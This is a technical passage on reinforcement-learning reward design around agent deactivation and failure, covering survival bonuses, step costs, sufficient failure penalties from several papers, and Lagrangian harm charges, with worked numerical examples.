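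Martin and colleagues prove that this happens in general. As AIXI survives, its belief in the true, dangerous environment never rises relative to its belief in the safe version, and falls each time the agent survives a real risk. Over time, its estimate of the chance of death on the path it is following approaches zero, whatever the true chance is.

AIXI may still believe that some actions would kill it, because it becomes sure of its immortality only by taking risks and surviving. In another of their examples, one action is always safe and the other amounts to jumping off a cliff. The agent never jumps, so it never gets evidence that the cliff is harmless and may go on believing that a jump would kill it.

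Designers restart most of the agents in this report after deactivation, and the learning algorithm keeps a record of the step that caused it, so it can learn from many deactivations. The survivor's error is a greater concern for an agent that learns during a single run. Such an agent could take four units of harm under a threshold of five and have no evidence from its own history that the fifth would deactivate it.

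#### Does missing probability mean death?

Hutter helped to propose interpreting the missing probability as a chance of death, but he has since questioned this. He and Wyeth know of no strong argument that it tends to match a real chance of death. It may only mean that one of the agent's hypotheses has stopped making predictions. They suggest treating it as total ignorance about what comes next and show what follows if the agent assumes the worst.

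When rewards are never negative and can be 0, the worst possible future gives a reward of 0 at every step, so the pessimistic agent assigns policies the same values as one that expects death. This changes when rewards lie between −1 and 0. Death would still give 0, the best available outcome, but the worst possible future gives −1 at every step, so the pessimistic agent wouldn't find the missing probability attractive. Wyeth and Hutter concede that ignorance doesn't in itself justify pessimism. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) keeps the death interpretation and extends it to the agent's own policy: if the probabilities of its actions add up to less than 1, the remainder is the chance that it fails to act and ceases to exist.

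The dispute matters little for a deactivation threshold, since the designer knows that the run ends and that the reward afterwards is 0.

### Step costs

Designers often give an agent a small penalty for every step so that it finishes its task quickly. The penalty makes any way of ending the run more attractive, including deactivation.

Suppose a robot has to reach a charging point 20 steps away. It receives a penalty of 1 for each step and a reward on arrival. It could also fall over on the first step, which would end the run with a total penalty of 1. With a discount factor of 0.9, the penalties for the full walk add up to 8.78, and a reward on the twentieth step is worth 13.5% of its undiscounted value. Walking is therefore better than falling only if the reward exceeds about 58. If the charging point were 5 steps away, a reward of about 4.7 would be enough. A reward large enough to make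 walking the better choice from a nearby starting point can be too small from a distant one.

*Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes* (2019) shows this effect in a simulated pendulum-balancing task. Ending a run early when the agent loses its balance usually speeds up learning. But when the rewards were negative, early endings created a false optimum, a policy that scored better than similar policies because it ended the run quickly. Rewarding good behaviour instead of using penalties, or adding a bonus for staying alive, avoided the problem. The paper argues that earlier work paid too little attention to the danger of combining early endings with negative rewards.

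The problem can also arise when nobody has chosen the constant. Some agents learn their reward from people who say which of two short clips of behaviour they prefer. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* points out that, under the common assumption that people compare the total reward in each clip, adding a constant to the reward leaves the predicted preferences unchanged. The comparisons therefore can't reveal the constant, although it may determine whether the agent gets more total reward by ending the run sooner. In a task that gives a reward of −1 per step until the agent reaches a goal, changing the reward to +1 makes every optimal policy avoid the goal.

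*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) describes one solution: include steps after the end of the run in the training data and give them a reward of 0. This provides a fixed point for measuring the other rewards. The paper suggests that the problem may partly explain why researchers in this area often give every run the same length.

*Reward Learning with Trees* (2022) instead chooses the sign of the learned reward deliberately. In its landing task, runs usually ended in success, so it made all the rewards negative to discourage the agent from delaying. The same choice would be a mistake in a task where runs usually ended in deactivation.

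### Imitation learning with rewards of one sign

In adversarial imitation learning, an agent learns from an expert's demonstrations without being told the reward. A second program, the discriminator, estimates the probability D that a step came from the expert, and the agent earns more reward for steps that look like the expert's. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) show in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* that the formula for turning D into a reward can matter as much as the demonstrations.

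One common formula, −log(1 − D), never gives a negative reward. It suits tasks where the agent has to stay upright, but in other tasks it gives the agent a reason to delay finishing. In one example, the expert moves from a first state to a second and then to the goal. With a discount factor of 0.99, an agent that copies the expert exactly earns 0.77, while an agent that goes back to the first state once before finishing earns about 1.06. The step back earns almost nothing, but it lets the agent collect the reward for the first move twice.

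Another formula, log D, never gives a positive reward, so the agent gains by ending its run early. A third formula, from a method called AIRL, can give positive or negative rewards. Early in training, the discriminator easily distinguishes the agent from an expert, so most rewards are negative, and agents commonly learn to finish early instead of imitating the expert.

Kostrikov and colleagues also tested how well an agent could do without learning anything from the expert. They fixed the discriminator's output at 0.5, which gave Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the same positive reward on every step. Hopper still scored about 1,000, roughly a third of the expert's score, and outperformed a robot trained to copy the expert's actions directly. A method can therefore appear to imitate well when much of its score comes from a built-in reward for staying upright.

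They fix this by learning a reward for the absorbing state too. They mark each state to show whether the run has ended, so the discriminator can estimate whether the expert would have ended it there. If the learned reward after the end is e per step, ending the run is worth γe/(1 − γ) instead of 0. Adding this total directly made training much less stable, so they had the algorithm learn the value step by step.

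They tested the remedy on a simulated robot arm that had to reach a block, or push one block next to another, as quickly as possible. With the always-positive reward and no special treatment of endings, the arm failed completely despite 600 demonstrations. Their full method learned quickly from human demonstrations. *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* (2021) describes a practical drawback of the remedy, which turns a finite task into an endless one and requires the designer to add the extra states to each simulation.

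### Bonuses for staying alive

When an agent ends its runs too early, the usual fix is a constant bonus for every step it survives, which remains standard in robotics. *HuMBLE* (2026), which trains robots to walk using human motion, includes this bonus to discourage early endings and keep the total reward positive.

A bonus that is too large has the opposite problem. Suppose a robot has three options at each step:

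- It can walk, which pays 2 and carries a 5% chance of a fall that ends the run.
- It can stand still, which pays 0 and is safe.
- It can throw itself forward, which pays 15 for the distance gained and ends the run.

With a discount factor of 0.9 and the bonus paid even on the last step, the options are worth:

| Bonus per step | Throw itself forward | Walk | Stand still |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | **15** | 13.8 | 0 |
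| 1 | 16 | **20.7** | 10 |
| 5 | 20 | 48.3 | **50** |

The robot walks if the bonus is between about 0.2 and 4.4. A smaller bonus makes it dive, and a larger one makes it stand still because walking puts too many future bonuses at risk. Reda, Tao and van de Panne (2020), in *Learning to Locomote*, tried bonuses of 0, 1 and 5 on a simulated walking task and similarly found that the character fell forward when the bonus was too small and stood still when it was too large.

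The right range also changes as the agent learns. If the chance of a fall is 20% per step instead of 5%, as it might be early in training, standing still becomes better than walking once the bonus passes about 1.1. A bonus that suits a skilled walker could therefore stop an unskilled one from practising.

### Survival as the only objective

Some researchers have gone further and dropped the task reward altogether. Yoshida (2016), in *On Reward Function for Survival*, asks what reward would make an agent live as long as possible. The chance of surviving many steps is the product of the chances of surviving each one, and taking logarithms turns that product into a sum. He therefore sets the reward for each step to

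log(probability of surviving the step).

Although this reward is never positive, it doesn't draw the agent towards death, because the steps that would bring death sooner carry larger penalties than the ones they avoid. The reward falls fastest on the most dangerous steps. With a discount factor of 0.95 and death worth 0, an agent that always has a 90% chance of surviving the next step has a value of −0.73, while one with a 50% chance has a value of −1.32. Certain death has a reward of minus infinity.

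Yoshida tested the reward in a three-by-three grid containing food and poison. The agent's battery lost one point per step and gained five from food. Survival was most likely at a charge of 60 and became less likely the further the charge was from 60. Eating poison halved the chance of surviving the step. A random agent lasted no more than about 25 steps. The trained agent lived much longer, kept its battery near 60 and typically ate no poison. It had no other task, however, so the experiment can't show whether such an agent would do useful work.

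Moazami and Doerschuk's CartPole agent, described earlier, learned to survive using only its failures. After each failure, their method gave the final state a danger score of 1 and multiplied that score by the discount factor for each step back. States more than a set number of steps before the end scored 0. The agent then predicted where each action would lead and chose the action with the least dangerous result.

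In the two-place example with a threshold of 5, the agent survives forever whether it always stays cool or takes four hot steps first. If survival is its only objective, it has no reason to prefer either policy. The objective therefore leaves most of its behaviour undecided, including its exposure and task reward.

### What to check before adding a penalty

Before adding any penalty, a designer should look at states where the agent is close to deactivation and compare the reward it would keep on its last step with the value of the best policy that avoids deactivation, including all negative and positive step rewards. If the last-step reward is larger, the ordinary rewards already favour deactivation, and a deactivation penalty would have to outweigh the difference. Penalising harm that the agent can't avoid could make deactivation more attractive, because it lowers the value of continuing.

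The designer should make this comparison using the discount factor from training, for the states nearest to and furthest from the goal. It also helps to compare working with standing still, since a bonus large enough to prevent early endings may also prevent useful work. If the agent learns its reward, the designer needs to know whether that reward is usually positive or negative and what reward the software assigns after a run ends.

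Two quick tests can reveal a bias that the calculation misses. One is to train the agent with the same positive reward on every step, as Kostrikov and colleagues did, and see how much of its usual score it still achieves. The other is to run the learning algorithm on both versions of the three-state world from *DERAIL*, one with rewards of +1 and one with rewards of −1. Both versions are needed because an algorithm biased towards early endings does well on the negative version and badly on the positive one, while an algorithm biased towards long runs does the reverse.

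## How large the penalty for deactivation must be

An agent in the two-place example with one unit of budget left can take one last hot step or stay in the cool place forever. A designer who wants it to stay cool can add a deactivation penalty P. The last hot step is then worth 3 − P instead of 3. If the designer also subtracts d from every reward, the agent stays cool when

P > (3 − d) − (1 − d)/(1 − γ).

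| Discount factor | Deduction | Last hot step, no penalty | Cool forever | Penalty needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 3 | 2 | More than 1 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 3 | 10 | None |
| 0.9 | 4 | −1 | −30 | More than 29 |

With a discount factor of 0.9 and the original rewards, the right-hand side is −7, so the designer could give the agent a bonus of up to 7 for ending its run and the agent would still stay in the cool place. With the deduction, every step in the cool place is a loss, and the penalty has to outweigh all future losses. A higher discount factor raises the required penalty because the agent gives those losses more weight. At a discount factor of 0.99 and the same deduction, the penalty would have to exceed 299.

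Once the penalty is large enough, increasing it further does not change the agent's behavior. With a threshold of 5 and a discount factor of 0.5, an agent takes four hot steps and then stays cool whether the penalty is 2 or 2 million, so it causes four units of harm in either case.

### Penalties that arrive late

The two-place agent can always refuse its last hot step, but in many physical tasks the fatal mistake comes well before the failure. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (Thomas, Luo and Ma, 2022) gives the example of a car in a doomed state, going too fast to stop before it hits a pedestrian even if it brakes at once. If the penalty comes only at the collision, the agent discounts it at the earlier step when braking would still help.

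Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Value Functions*, work out how large a penalty has to be to make up for this delay. They divide the states that haven't failed into doomed states and safe states, from which the agent can avoid failure forever. They also assume a limit T on the number of steps an agent can spend doomed before it fails. Any penalty above the following amount is then enough:

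P* = [R_doomed × (1 − γ^(T+1))/(1 − γ) + (R_leave − R_stay)/γ − V_worst] / γ^T

- R_doomed is the highest reward the agent can get in a doomed or failed state. The fraction next to it adds up that reward over the T + 1 steps up to and including the failure.
- R_leave is the highest reward for any action that leads to a doomed or failed state, and R_stay is the lowest reward for any action that leads to a safe one. Their difference is the most the agent could gain on the step where it gives up its safety.
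- V_worst is the value of the worst safe state, assuming the agent follows the best safe policy from there.
- Dividing by γ^T makes up for the discounting of a penalty that may be T steps away.

The formula compares the best result a doomed agent could get with the worst a safe agent might have to accept. In the two-place example, T is 0 because there are no doomed states, and R_doomed is 0 because nothing follows deactivation. At a discount factor of 0.5, the formula gives (3 − 1)/0.5 − 2 = 2. Massiani and colleagues apply the penalty one step after the fatal action, so a penalty of 2 is worth 1 on the last hot step, which matches the table exactly.

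The delay has a much larger effect. For example, suppose the discount factor is 0.99, rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the worst safe state has a value of 0.

| Longest time from doom to failure | Sufficient penalty |
|---|---|
| 0 steps | 2 |
| 10 steps | 13 |
| 100 steps | 177 |
| 500 steps | About 15,000 |

An agent that is doomed for 10 steps can collect at most 10.5 in discounted reward, plus 1.0 for the step on which it became doomed. Dividing the total by 0.99¹⁰, or 0.904, gives a sufficient penalty of 12.7. For 500 steps, the reward at stake is only about nine times as large, because rewards of 1 per step can add up to at most 100 at this discount factor. But the agent gives the penalty only 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or 0.66%, of its full weight, so the penalty must be much larger. A more short-sighted agent needs a larger penalty. For 100 steps of doom, lowering the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.9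 raises the sufficient penalty from 177 to about 420,000.

These amounts are sufficient, but a smaller penalty may also work. The formula assumes that the best doomed rewards, the longest delay and the worst safe state all coincide, which need not happen in a real task. Designers also rarely know T or V_worst, so the formula is more useful for showing which quantities matter than for calculating an exact penalty.

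### Why a larger penalty does no harm in theory

An agent that starts in a safe state and follows a safe policy never receives the penalty, so the size of the penalty doesn't affect that policy's value. An agent whose policy leads into a doomed state receives the penalty within T steps, so the value of that policy falls as the penalty grows. Once the penalty exceeds P*, every action that gives up safety is worth less than every action that keeps it. The agent then chooses only among safe policies, based on task reward alone.

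Massiani and colleagues conclude that the penalised problem and the problem with an absolute ban on failure have the same solutions. A designer who doesn't know P* can therefore set a high penalty without making the optimal policy more cautious. For example, the agent will still walk along the edge of a cliff if that is the quickest route and there is no risk of falling.

This result covers only safe starting states. If the agent can no longer avoid failure, the penalty does affect its behaviour, because an agent that discounts the future prefers to receive a penalty later. With a penalty of 15,000 and a discount factor of 0.99, delaying failure by one step is worth up to 150, far more than any task reward in the example. The agent may then do whatever prolongs its run, and so spend more steps in danger.

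### Penalising the earliest doomed state

Enlarging the final penalty is an inefficient way to deal with a long delay. In the example with 500 steps of doom, a designer who could recognise the first doomed state could give the penalty there instead. It would need to be only a little over 100 to cancel the reward the agent could still collect before failing. If the designer also ended the run there, a penalty slightly above 2 would be enough.

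Massiani and colleagues illustrate the effect of delay with a robot on a shelf. The robot loses 1 per unit of time while it is on the shelf, except at the far end, where it loses nothing. If it goes over the near edge, it gains 1 per unit of time while it falls, and then it breaks. A robot at the near edge needs 5 units of time to reach the far end, so falling is tempting. With a discount rate that shrinks rewards to 37% of their value over one unit of time, their formula gives:

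| Time spent falling | Penalty needed when the robot hits the ground |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4.4 |
| 3 | 39 |
| 5 | 295 |

A penalty applied when the robot goes over the edge would need to be only about 2, even for the longest fall. Massiani and colleagues conclude more generally that when one doomed state leads to another, the designer should penalise the earlier one.

A robot with a higher discount factor would give more weight to the final penalty, but also to the losses on the way to the far end. With a fall lasting 1 unit of time, the required penalty is 27 when the discount factor is very low, drops to about 4.2 as the discount factor rises, and then climbs towards 6. Raising the discount factor is therefore not a reliable substitute for an earlier penalty.

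The difficulty is knowing which states are doomed. One method is to set every task reward to 0 and keep only the penalty. Safe states then have a value of 0 and doomed states have a negative value, so a designer with a good simulator can tell them apart. But the gap can be small. It was about 0.005 in a simulated satellite that Massiani and colleagues used, with a penalty of 1 and a reward only at the target. A learned estimate could easily miss a difference that small.

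If the designer fails to label some doomed states, the penalty comes later than it could have and must be larger. If the designer penalises a safe state, the agent may avoid a state it could have used. A cautious designer could start by penalising the states that are certainly doomed, such as those where a robot is already in mid-air. This shortens the delay without ruling out any safe behaviour.

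### The effect of the task reward

The satellite example also shows how much the required penalty depends on the ordinary rewards. The satellite could fire a thruster towards or away from the planet. It failed by crashing if it came within a distance of 1, or by losing radio contact if it went beyond 15. Its target was a stable position at a distance of 10. The discount factor was 0.6.

When the satellite received a reward of 1 at the target and 0 everywhere else, any penalty above 0 met the conditions of the theorem. The satellite needed no penalty to behave safely, since it could reach the target from every safe state and could earn nothing after it was doomed. But rewards this sparse are hard to learn from, so designers usually add rewards that guide the agent.

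Massiani and colleagues tried two such additions. The first gave a reward of 1 whenever the satellite was within a distance of 1 from the target, whatever its speed. A satellite passing through too fast to recover still received the reward, and the required penalty rose to 111. The second subtracted reward for high speed and thruster use. Some safe states then had low values because the satellite had to slow down or use fuel to stay safe, and the required penalty was 136. Both penalties are more than a hundred times the reward for a good step, partly because the discount factor is so low that a penalty nine steps away keeps only 1% of its weight.

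The designer can avoid this problem by adding extra rewards only in safe states and extra penalties only in doomed ones, since these never increase the deactivation penalty required. Rewards in doomed states and penalties in safe states can increase it, for the same reason that, as described earlier, subtracting a constant from every reward makes deactivation more attractive.

### A cost that repeats after failure

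Thomas and colleagues use a different arrangement. Their agent stays in the failed state forever, on paper, and receives −C at every step. If failure follows within H steps of an unsafe action, the cost is large enough when

C > (r_max − r_min)/γ^H − r_max,

where r_max and r_min are the highest and lowest task rewards. The proof compares two extremes. An agent that takes an unsafe action gets at most r_max for H steps and then −C forever. An agent that stays safe gets at least r_min forever.

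With rewards between 0 and 1, a discount factor of 0.99 and H = 10, C must exceed 0.106. A penalty of 0.106 at every step forever is equivalent to a single penalty of 10.6, which is close to Massiani and colleagues' bound of 13. Their bound is higher because they allow the agent two more steps of reward before its rewards stop. With H = 500, the equivalent single penalty is about 15,100.

Thomas and colleagues built this formula into a learning algorithm. The algorithm learns a model of how actions affect the world and uses it to predict the next 10 steps. After each run, it recalculates C from the highest and lowest rewards received so far. The designer has to supply H and a test for failure, but doesn't have to specify which states are doomed.

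Estimating C from observed rewards makes it sensitive to single events. If an agent that has only seen rewards between 0 and 1 receives a reward of −1, C jumps from 0.11 to 1.21, so the penalty may have been too small until then. The formula can also give a negative C. If rewards lie between 1 and 2, for example, the agent loses so much by failing that it needs no penalty.

The experiments used four simulated robots, with five training runs for each. The task reward left out the usual bonus for staying upright, so that it would not already discourage falling. The agent earned at least as much reward as several safe learning methods that had no model of the world, with a fraction of their failures. The same algorithm with C set to 0 learned about as quickly but failed more often. With C fixed by hand, larger values led to fewer failures but slower gains in task reward. In theory, optimal policies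 face no such trade-off once C is large enough, so the trade-off must come from the learning process.

Honari, Tamizi and Najjaran (2024), in *Safety Optimized Reinforcement Learning via Multi-Objective Policy Optimization*, reuse the formula without a model of the world. Their algorithm also estimates the chance of future failure and shrinks positive rewards as that chance rises, which warns the agent before the penalty arrives. They tested it on seven robot tasks, including one in which a robot hand had to turn an egg without pressing harder than 20 newtons. They compared it with six other methods, one of which used only the penalty from Thomas and colleagues' formula. The new algorithm had fewer failures overall and similar or higher task reward. So a penalty large enough for an optimal agent still left room to improve agents that were learning.

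The safety condition was also a poor guide to the best setting. On a two-legged walker, less cautious settings produced more reward and fewer failures, even where the safety guarantee no longer applied. A four-legged robot did better with more cautious settings.

### When outcomes are random

Massiani and colleagues prove their theorem for worlds without chance, where each action has one predictable result. Chance can raise the required penalty enormously. Suppose the two-place agent has one unit of budget left, a discount factor of 0.9 and the original rewards, but the hot place now does harm with probability q at each step. The agent avoids it when

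P > 2/q − 9.

If harm is certain, no penalty is necessary, as before. If the chance of harm is 10%, the penalty must exceed 11, and if it is 1%, the penalty must exceed 191. For a one-in-a-million chance, it must exceed about 2 million. The rarer the failure, the less a given penalty lowers the agent's average reward, so a larger penalty is needed to make the agent give up the extra reward.

The agent would also have trouble learning from such a penalty. In 100,000 hot steps, it has a 90% chance of never experiencing the one-in-a-million failure. If it never does, it can't learn from the penalty to avoid the hot place, however large the penalty is.

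Chance also changes which states count as safe. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, by Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, defines the safe set for random worlds as the largest set of states in which the agent can remain whatever happens. An action is safe only if every possible result stays inside that set. Massiani and colleagues expect their theorem to extend to this kind of set. If a strong enough gust of wind could knock a robot over from any position, the set would be empty and the theorem would give no guidance. Massiani and colleagues expect penalties to make the policy worse at the task in that case.

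#### The Minmax penalty

Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, set a more modest aim for random worlds. They look for a penalty that makes the agent's chance of ending in an unsafe state as low as possible, even if it can't be zero. Their agents must eventually reach some final state, safe or unsafe, and don't discount the future. The "Minmax penalty" is

(R_max − R_min) × D / C,

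or the size of the lowest ordinary reward if that is a larger penalty. D, the diameter, is the greatest expected number of steps before a run ends, over all starting states and all policies that eventually finish. C here stands for controllability, the smallest difference that a change of policy makes to the chance of a safe ending, measured in the state where the difference is greatest.

The calculation is similar to the one for the hot place. A riskier policy can gain at most (R_max − R_min) × D in ordinary reward. If it also raises the chance of failure by at least C, it incurs an expected extra penalty of at least C times the penalty. Setting the penalty to (R_max − R_min) × D / C therefore makes the expected extra penalty at least as large as the gain. Suppose rewards range from −1 to 0 and D is 20. If the riskier policy always fails and the safest never does, C is 1 and the penalty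 is 20. If the safest policy lowers the chance of failure by only 5 percentage points, C is 0.05 and the penalty is 400.

Read literally, the definition of C also compares policies that are equally safe, such as two clear routes to the same goal, which would make C 0. The formula makes sense only for policies whose chances of a safe ending differ. *ROSARL* also claims that any penalty smaller than the formula's leads to unsafe behaviour, which can't be true for every task. Suppose one action ends the run safely with a reward of 1 and another ends it unsafely with a reward of 0. The formula gives a penalty of 1, but the agent already prefers the safe ending without any penalty.

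An agent can't easily measure D or C, because both depend on policies it has never tried. Nangue Tasse and colleagues therefore estimate the penalty from the values the agent is already learning. The agent records its highest and lowest value estimates and uses the difference as the penalty. This method treats C as 1, but the estimated penalty grows in random worlds, because each accidental failure lowers some value estimates.

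This feedback has no obvious upper limit. Suppose the highest value is 1 and the penalty is 5. In a state where failure is certain on the next step, the value estimate approaches −5. The difference between the highest and lowest values is now 6, so the penalty rises to 6 and the estimate for that state starts to fall again. The penalty stops growing only when the agent stops visiting such states, or visits them too rarely for the estimates to catch up.

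In their experiments, the method reduced failures in both simple and complex settings:

- In a small grid with lava, the agent received 1 for reaching the goal and −0.1 for each step, and a random move replaced its chosen move 25% of the time. Among fixed penalties from 0 to 5, small ones led to unsafe policies and large ones slowed learning. The learned penalty gave a good balance between the two. When Nangue Tasse and colleagues varied the rate of random moves between 0 and 50%, the learned penalty grew with it and the agent took longer, safer routes.
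- In a simulated robot task with obstacles, every collision ended the run with a reward of −1. Over ten training runs, an ordinary learning method and two that limit harm all kept colliding fairly often, even with the permitted harm set to 0. Replacing the −1 with the learned penalty sharply reduced collisions, at some cost in task reward.

In another robot task, with a single large obstacle, changing the amount of randomness had little effect on failures or reward. *ROSARL*, a later poster by Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2024), reports that the robot does choose between a short and a long safe route depending on the noise. *An Unreasonably Simple Approach to Safe RL*, by Nangue Tasse, Nemecek and colleagues (2026), keeps only the difference between the highest and lowest value estimates as the penalty. This adds no settings for the designer to tune, and the paper reports that agents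 learn safe policies with it in complex control tasks.

### The penalty as a permitted detour

A designer may find it easier to choose a penalty by asking how many extra steps the agent should take to avoid failure. Leahy, Mann and Serlin (2023), in *Safety-Aware Task Composition for Discrete and Continuous Reinforcement Learning*, express penalties as multiples of the penalty for one ordinary step. In a predictable world without discounting, that multiple is the largest number of extra steps the agent will take to avoid the penalty. If the penalty is 0.1 for each step and 5 for entering a forbidden area, the agent will make a detour of up to 50 steps. If the only route around the area is 60 steps longer, the agent will go through it.

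To make sure the agent always takes the detour, the multiple must be at least as large as the longest route it might need. Leahy and colleagues also rank several kinds of mistake, and each more serious level multiplies the penalty again. With a multiple of 50, the levels are:

| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| Ordinary step | −0.1 |
| Step through an undesirable area | −5 |
| Step through a strictly forbidden area, or ending the run at a goal that doesn't satisfy the task | −250 |
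| Ending the run anywhere other than the chosen goal | −12,500 |

If each penalty is 50 times the one below it, the agent will accept up to 50 undesirable steps to avoid one forbidden step. But after three such multiplications, the largest penalty is 125,000 times the penalty for an ordinary step. Leahy and colleagues found that smaller multiples often worked in practice and made learning faster.

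When failure is uncertain, the agent compares the detour with the expected penalty. If each step has a penalty of 0.1, a shortcut with a 1% risk of a penalty of 100 has an expected penalty of 1, the same as a detour of 10 extra steps. A designer who wants the agent to walk 200 extra steps to avoid that risk needs to raise the penalty for failure to 2,000.

Discounting limits how far this reading applies. With a discount factor of 0.99, a penalty of 0.1 per step adds up to only 10, even if the agent walks forever. If the only route to the goal passed through a place where the immediate penalty exceeded the reward for reaching the goal by more than 10, the agent would do better to wander forever. A penalty that large makes the agent give up the task instead of taking a longer detour.

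### When the designer accepts some risk

The theorem in *Safe Value Functions* applies only when the designer tolerates no risk. Many designers would accept a small chance of failure for better performance, and a fixed penalty handles this trade-off poorly. Massiani and colleagues show this with a single decision. The agent can stay where it is and earn nothing, or take an action that earns 1 but leads to certain failure. Its discount factor is 0.1, and the designer allows a discounted risk of 0.01.

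The failure comes one step later, so it counts as 0.1 in this measure of risk. If the agent takes the risky action with probability θ, its risk is 0.1θ, so θ can be at most 0.1 under the limit of 0.01. The agent earns more as θ rises, so the best policy within the limit takes the risky action 10% of the time.

With a deactivation penalty P, the agent's expected total in this example is

0.1 × θ × (1 − 0.1P).

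If P is less than 10, the total rises with θ, so the agent always takes the risky action. If P is more than 10, the agent never takes it. At exactly 10, the total is 0 for every θ, so the agent has no reason to prefer 10% to 0% or 100%. Therefore, no penalty makes the desired policy the agent's only best choice.

The same thing happens in the two-place example at a discount factor of 0.5. With a penalty of exactly 1, the last hot step and staying cool are both worth 2, so any mixture of the two is equally good.

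A general theorem about limits on average harm guarantees that some penalty makes the desired policy one of the best. Here, a penalty of P = 10 makes θ = 0.1 one of the best choices, but a learning algorithm that looks for any best policy could return one that always fails. A fixed penalty subtracts the same amount of reward for each failure but doesn't limit the number of failures. A designer who wants a particular failure rate has to measure the rate and enforce it separately, for example by adjusting the penalty during training.

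Requiring zero risk avoids the problem because it simply restricts which states the agent may enter. Within the safe states, the agent solves an ordinary task and never needs to choose at random.

### Large penalties and neural networks

The proof that a larger penalty does no harm assumes that the agent represents the value of each state separately. Most modern agents estimate values with a neural network, which uses the same parameters for all states. An update that lowers the value of a doomed state can also lower the value of a similar safe state nearby. Massiani and colleagues acknowledge that their proof does not hold in this case, and leave open whether any finite penalty guarantees a safe and optimal policy.

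Large penalties also make learning numerically harder. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, the values of safe states lie between 0 and 100. If the final penalty is 15,000, a 1% error in estimating it is 150, which is larger than the whole range of values the agent needs to compare in its ordinary task. Learning algorithms commonly minimize squared error, so an error of 15,000 counts 22,500 times as much as an error of 100, and a few failures can dominate training. Sootla and colleagues blamed the same kind of numerical problem for the extra harm they saw with their largest penalties.

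Like large survival bonuses, large penalties can stop an unskilled agent from practising. Suppose crossing a narrow bridge leads to rewards worth 100, but the agent currently falls off in 1% of attempts. With a penalty of 1,000 for falling, falls subtract an average of 10 per attempt, so crossing is still worthwhile. With a penalty of 15,000, they subtract an average of 150, and the agent learns to avoid the bridge.

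Penalties can still work with neural networks. Massiani and colleagues cite a benchmark of simulated robots in which penalty-based methods kept to the safety limits and outperformed CPO, which restricts each policy update instead. They advise using the smallest penalty that is large enough, and an earlier penalty for doomed states helps keep it small. Leahy and colleagues let their agent learn to reach its goals before they added penalties, because penalties had made it harder for their networks to settle on a policy, partly because an inexperienced agent received so many of them.

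## Charging a penalty for each harmful input

With a deactivation threshold of 5, the two-place agent can take four units of harm without consequence, because only the fifth ends its run. A penalty of c per unit reduces its reward from the first unit. A hot step then gives a reward of 3 − c and a cool step still gives 1, so the agent gets 2 − c more from a hot step than from a cool one.

At a discount factor of 0.9, a constant charge below 2 doesn't change the agent's behaviour. It still takes four hot steps and then stays cool. A charge of 1.9 lowers its total reward from 16.88 to 10.34 without preventing any harm, while a charge of 2.1 keeps it out of the hot place. No constant charge makes taking one, two or three units of harm the agent's single best choice.

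The cut-off of 2 applies at any discount factor, because the reward and the charge arrive on the same step. If the harm arrived ten steps after the hot step that caused it, an agent with a discount factor of 0.9 would give the charge only 35% of its full weight, and the cut-off would rise to about 5.7. Delay also raises the required deactivation penalty for the same reason.

The charge sets how much extra reward the agent must gain before it accepts a unit of harm. With a charge of 2.5, the agent would refuse the hot place but accept harm in a place with a reward of 5. The threshold limits the total harm. Without one, an agent with a charge below 2 would stay in the hot place forever and accumulate harm without limit.

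A constant charge has a stronger effect on an agent that can't see its harm count. If that agent must go to the same place at every step, staying hot until deactivation is worth about 4.10 × (3 − c), where c is the charge. This falls below 10, the value of staying in the cool place, once c passes 0.56. A charge of 1 therefore keeps the agent in the cool place, while an agent that sees its count would still take four units.

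### Constant, rising and step-shaped charges

The penalty can also depend on how much harm the agent has already taken. Suppose it is 0.75 for the first unit, 1.5 for the second, 2.25 for the third and so on. The agent takes two units, because the penalty for each is less than the 2 it gains from a hot step, and does not take the third. Its total reward is 11.7, compared with 10 for staying cool throughout. It would stop at two units even without a deactivation threshold.

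A step-shaped charge stays low up to a certain harm count and then jumps. If the first two units cost 0.5 each and every later unit costs 5, the agent again stops at two. The three kinds of charge behave differently when the designer misjudges how much the agent gains from harm. With a threshold of 5, the agent takes the following amounts:

| Extra reward from a hot step | Constant charge of 2.25 | Rising charge | Step-shaped charge |
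|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 units | 1 unit | 2 units |
| 2 | 0 units | 2 units | 2 units |
| 2.5 | 4 units | 3 units | 2 units |
| 3.5 | 4 units | 4 units | 2 units |
| 6 | 4 units | 4 units | 4 units |

A small error in estimating the extra reward can change exposure from zero to four units under the constant charge, but only by about one unit under the rising charge. The step-shaped charge holds exposure at two units over the widest range, but it lets the agent take two units for a small gain where the constant charge would prevent all harm.

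Rising and step-shaped charges work as intended only if the agent can observe its harm count. Otherwise, the same action in the same apparent state brings a different charge each time, and nothing the agent observes explains the difference. These charges also penalize concentrated harm more than scattered harm. Under the rising charge, ten units in one run add up to a penalty of 41.25, while one unit in each of ten runs adds up to 7.50. That suits a motor that tolerates a little overheating but not a lot. It makes less sense if each unit is an injury to a different bystander.

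These figures describe an agent that has already found its best policy. A designer could also discourage later harm more strongly by making deactivation more likely as the harm count grows.

### Letting training set the charge

Designers rarely know how much reward an agent gains from each unit of harm. Many therefore choose a limit on average harm and let the training software find the charge. In this method the charge is called a Lagrange multiplier, written λ. OmniSafe's *Lagrangian Methods*, part of the documentation for a software library, gives the usual update after each batch of runs:

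new λ = old λ + η × (average harm − limit), or 0 if the result is negative.

The step size η determines how quickly the charge changes. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes λ as a learned price that rises when harm exceeds the limit and can fall when the agent is safely below it.

Suppose the limit in the two-place example is an average of 2 units per run, η is 0.15, and the agent finds its best policy after every update. At first it takes four units, which is 2 above the limit, so λ rises by 0.3 each time. After seven updates λ reaches 2.1 and harm drops to zero. The next update lowers λ to 1.8, and the agent goes back to taking four units. From then on it alternates between four and zero, which averages exactly 2, but it never learns a policy that takes two units. A smaller η would make the changes in λ smaller, but harm would still swing between four and zero.

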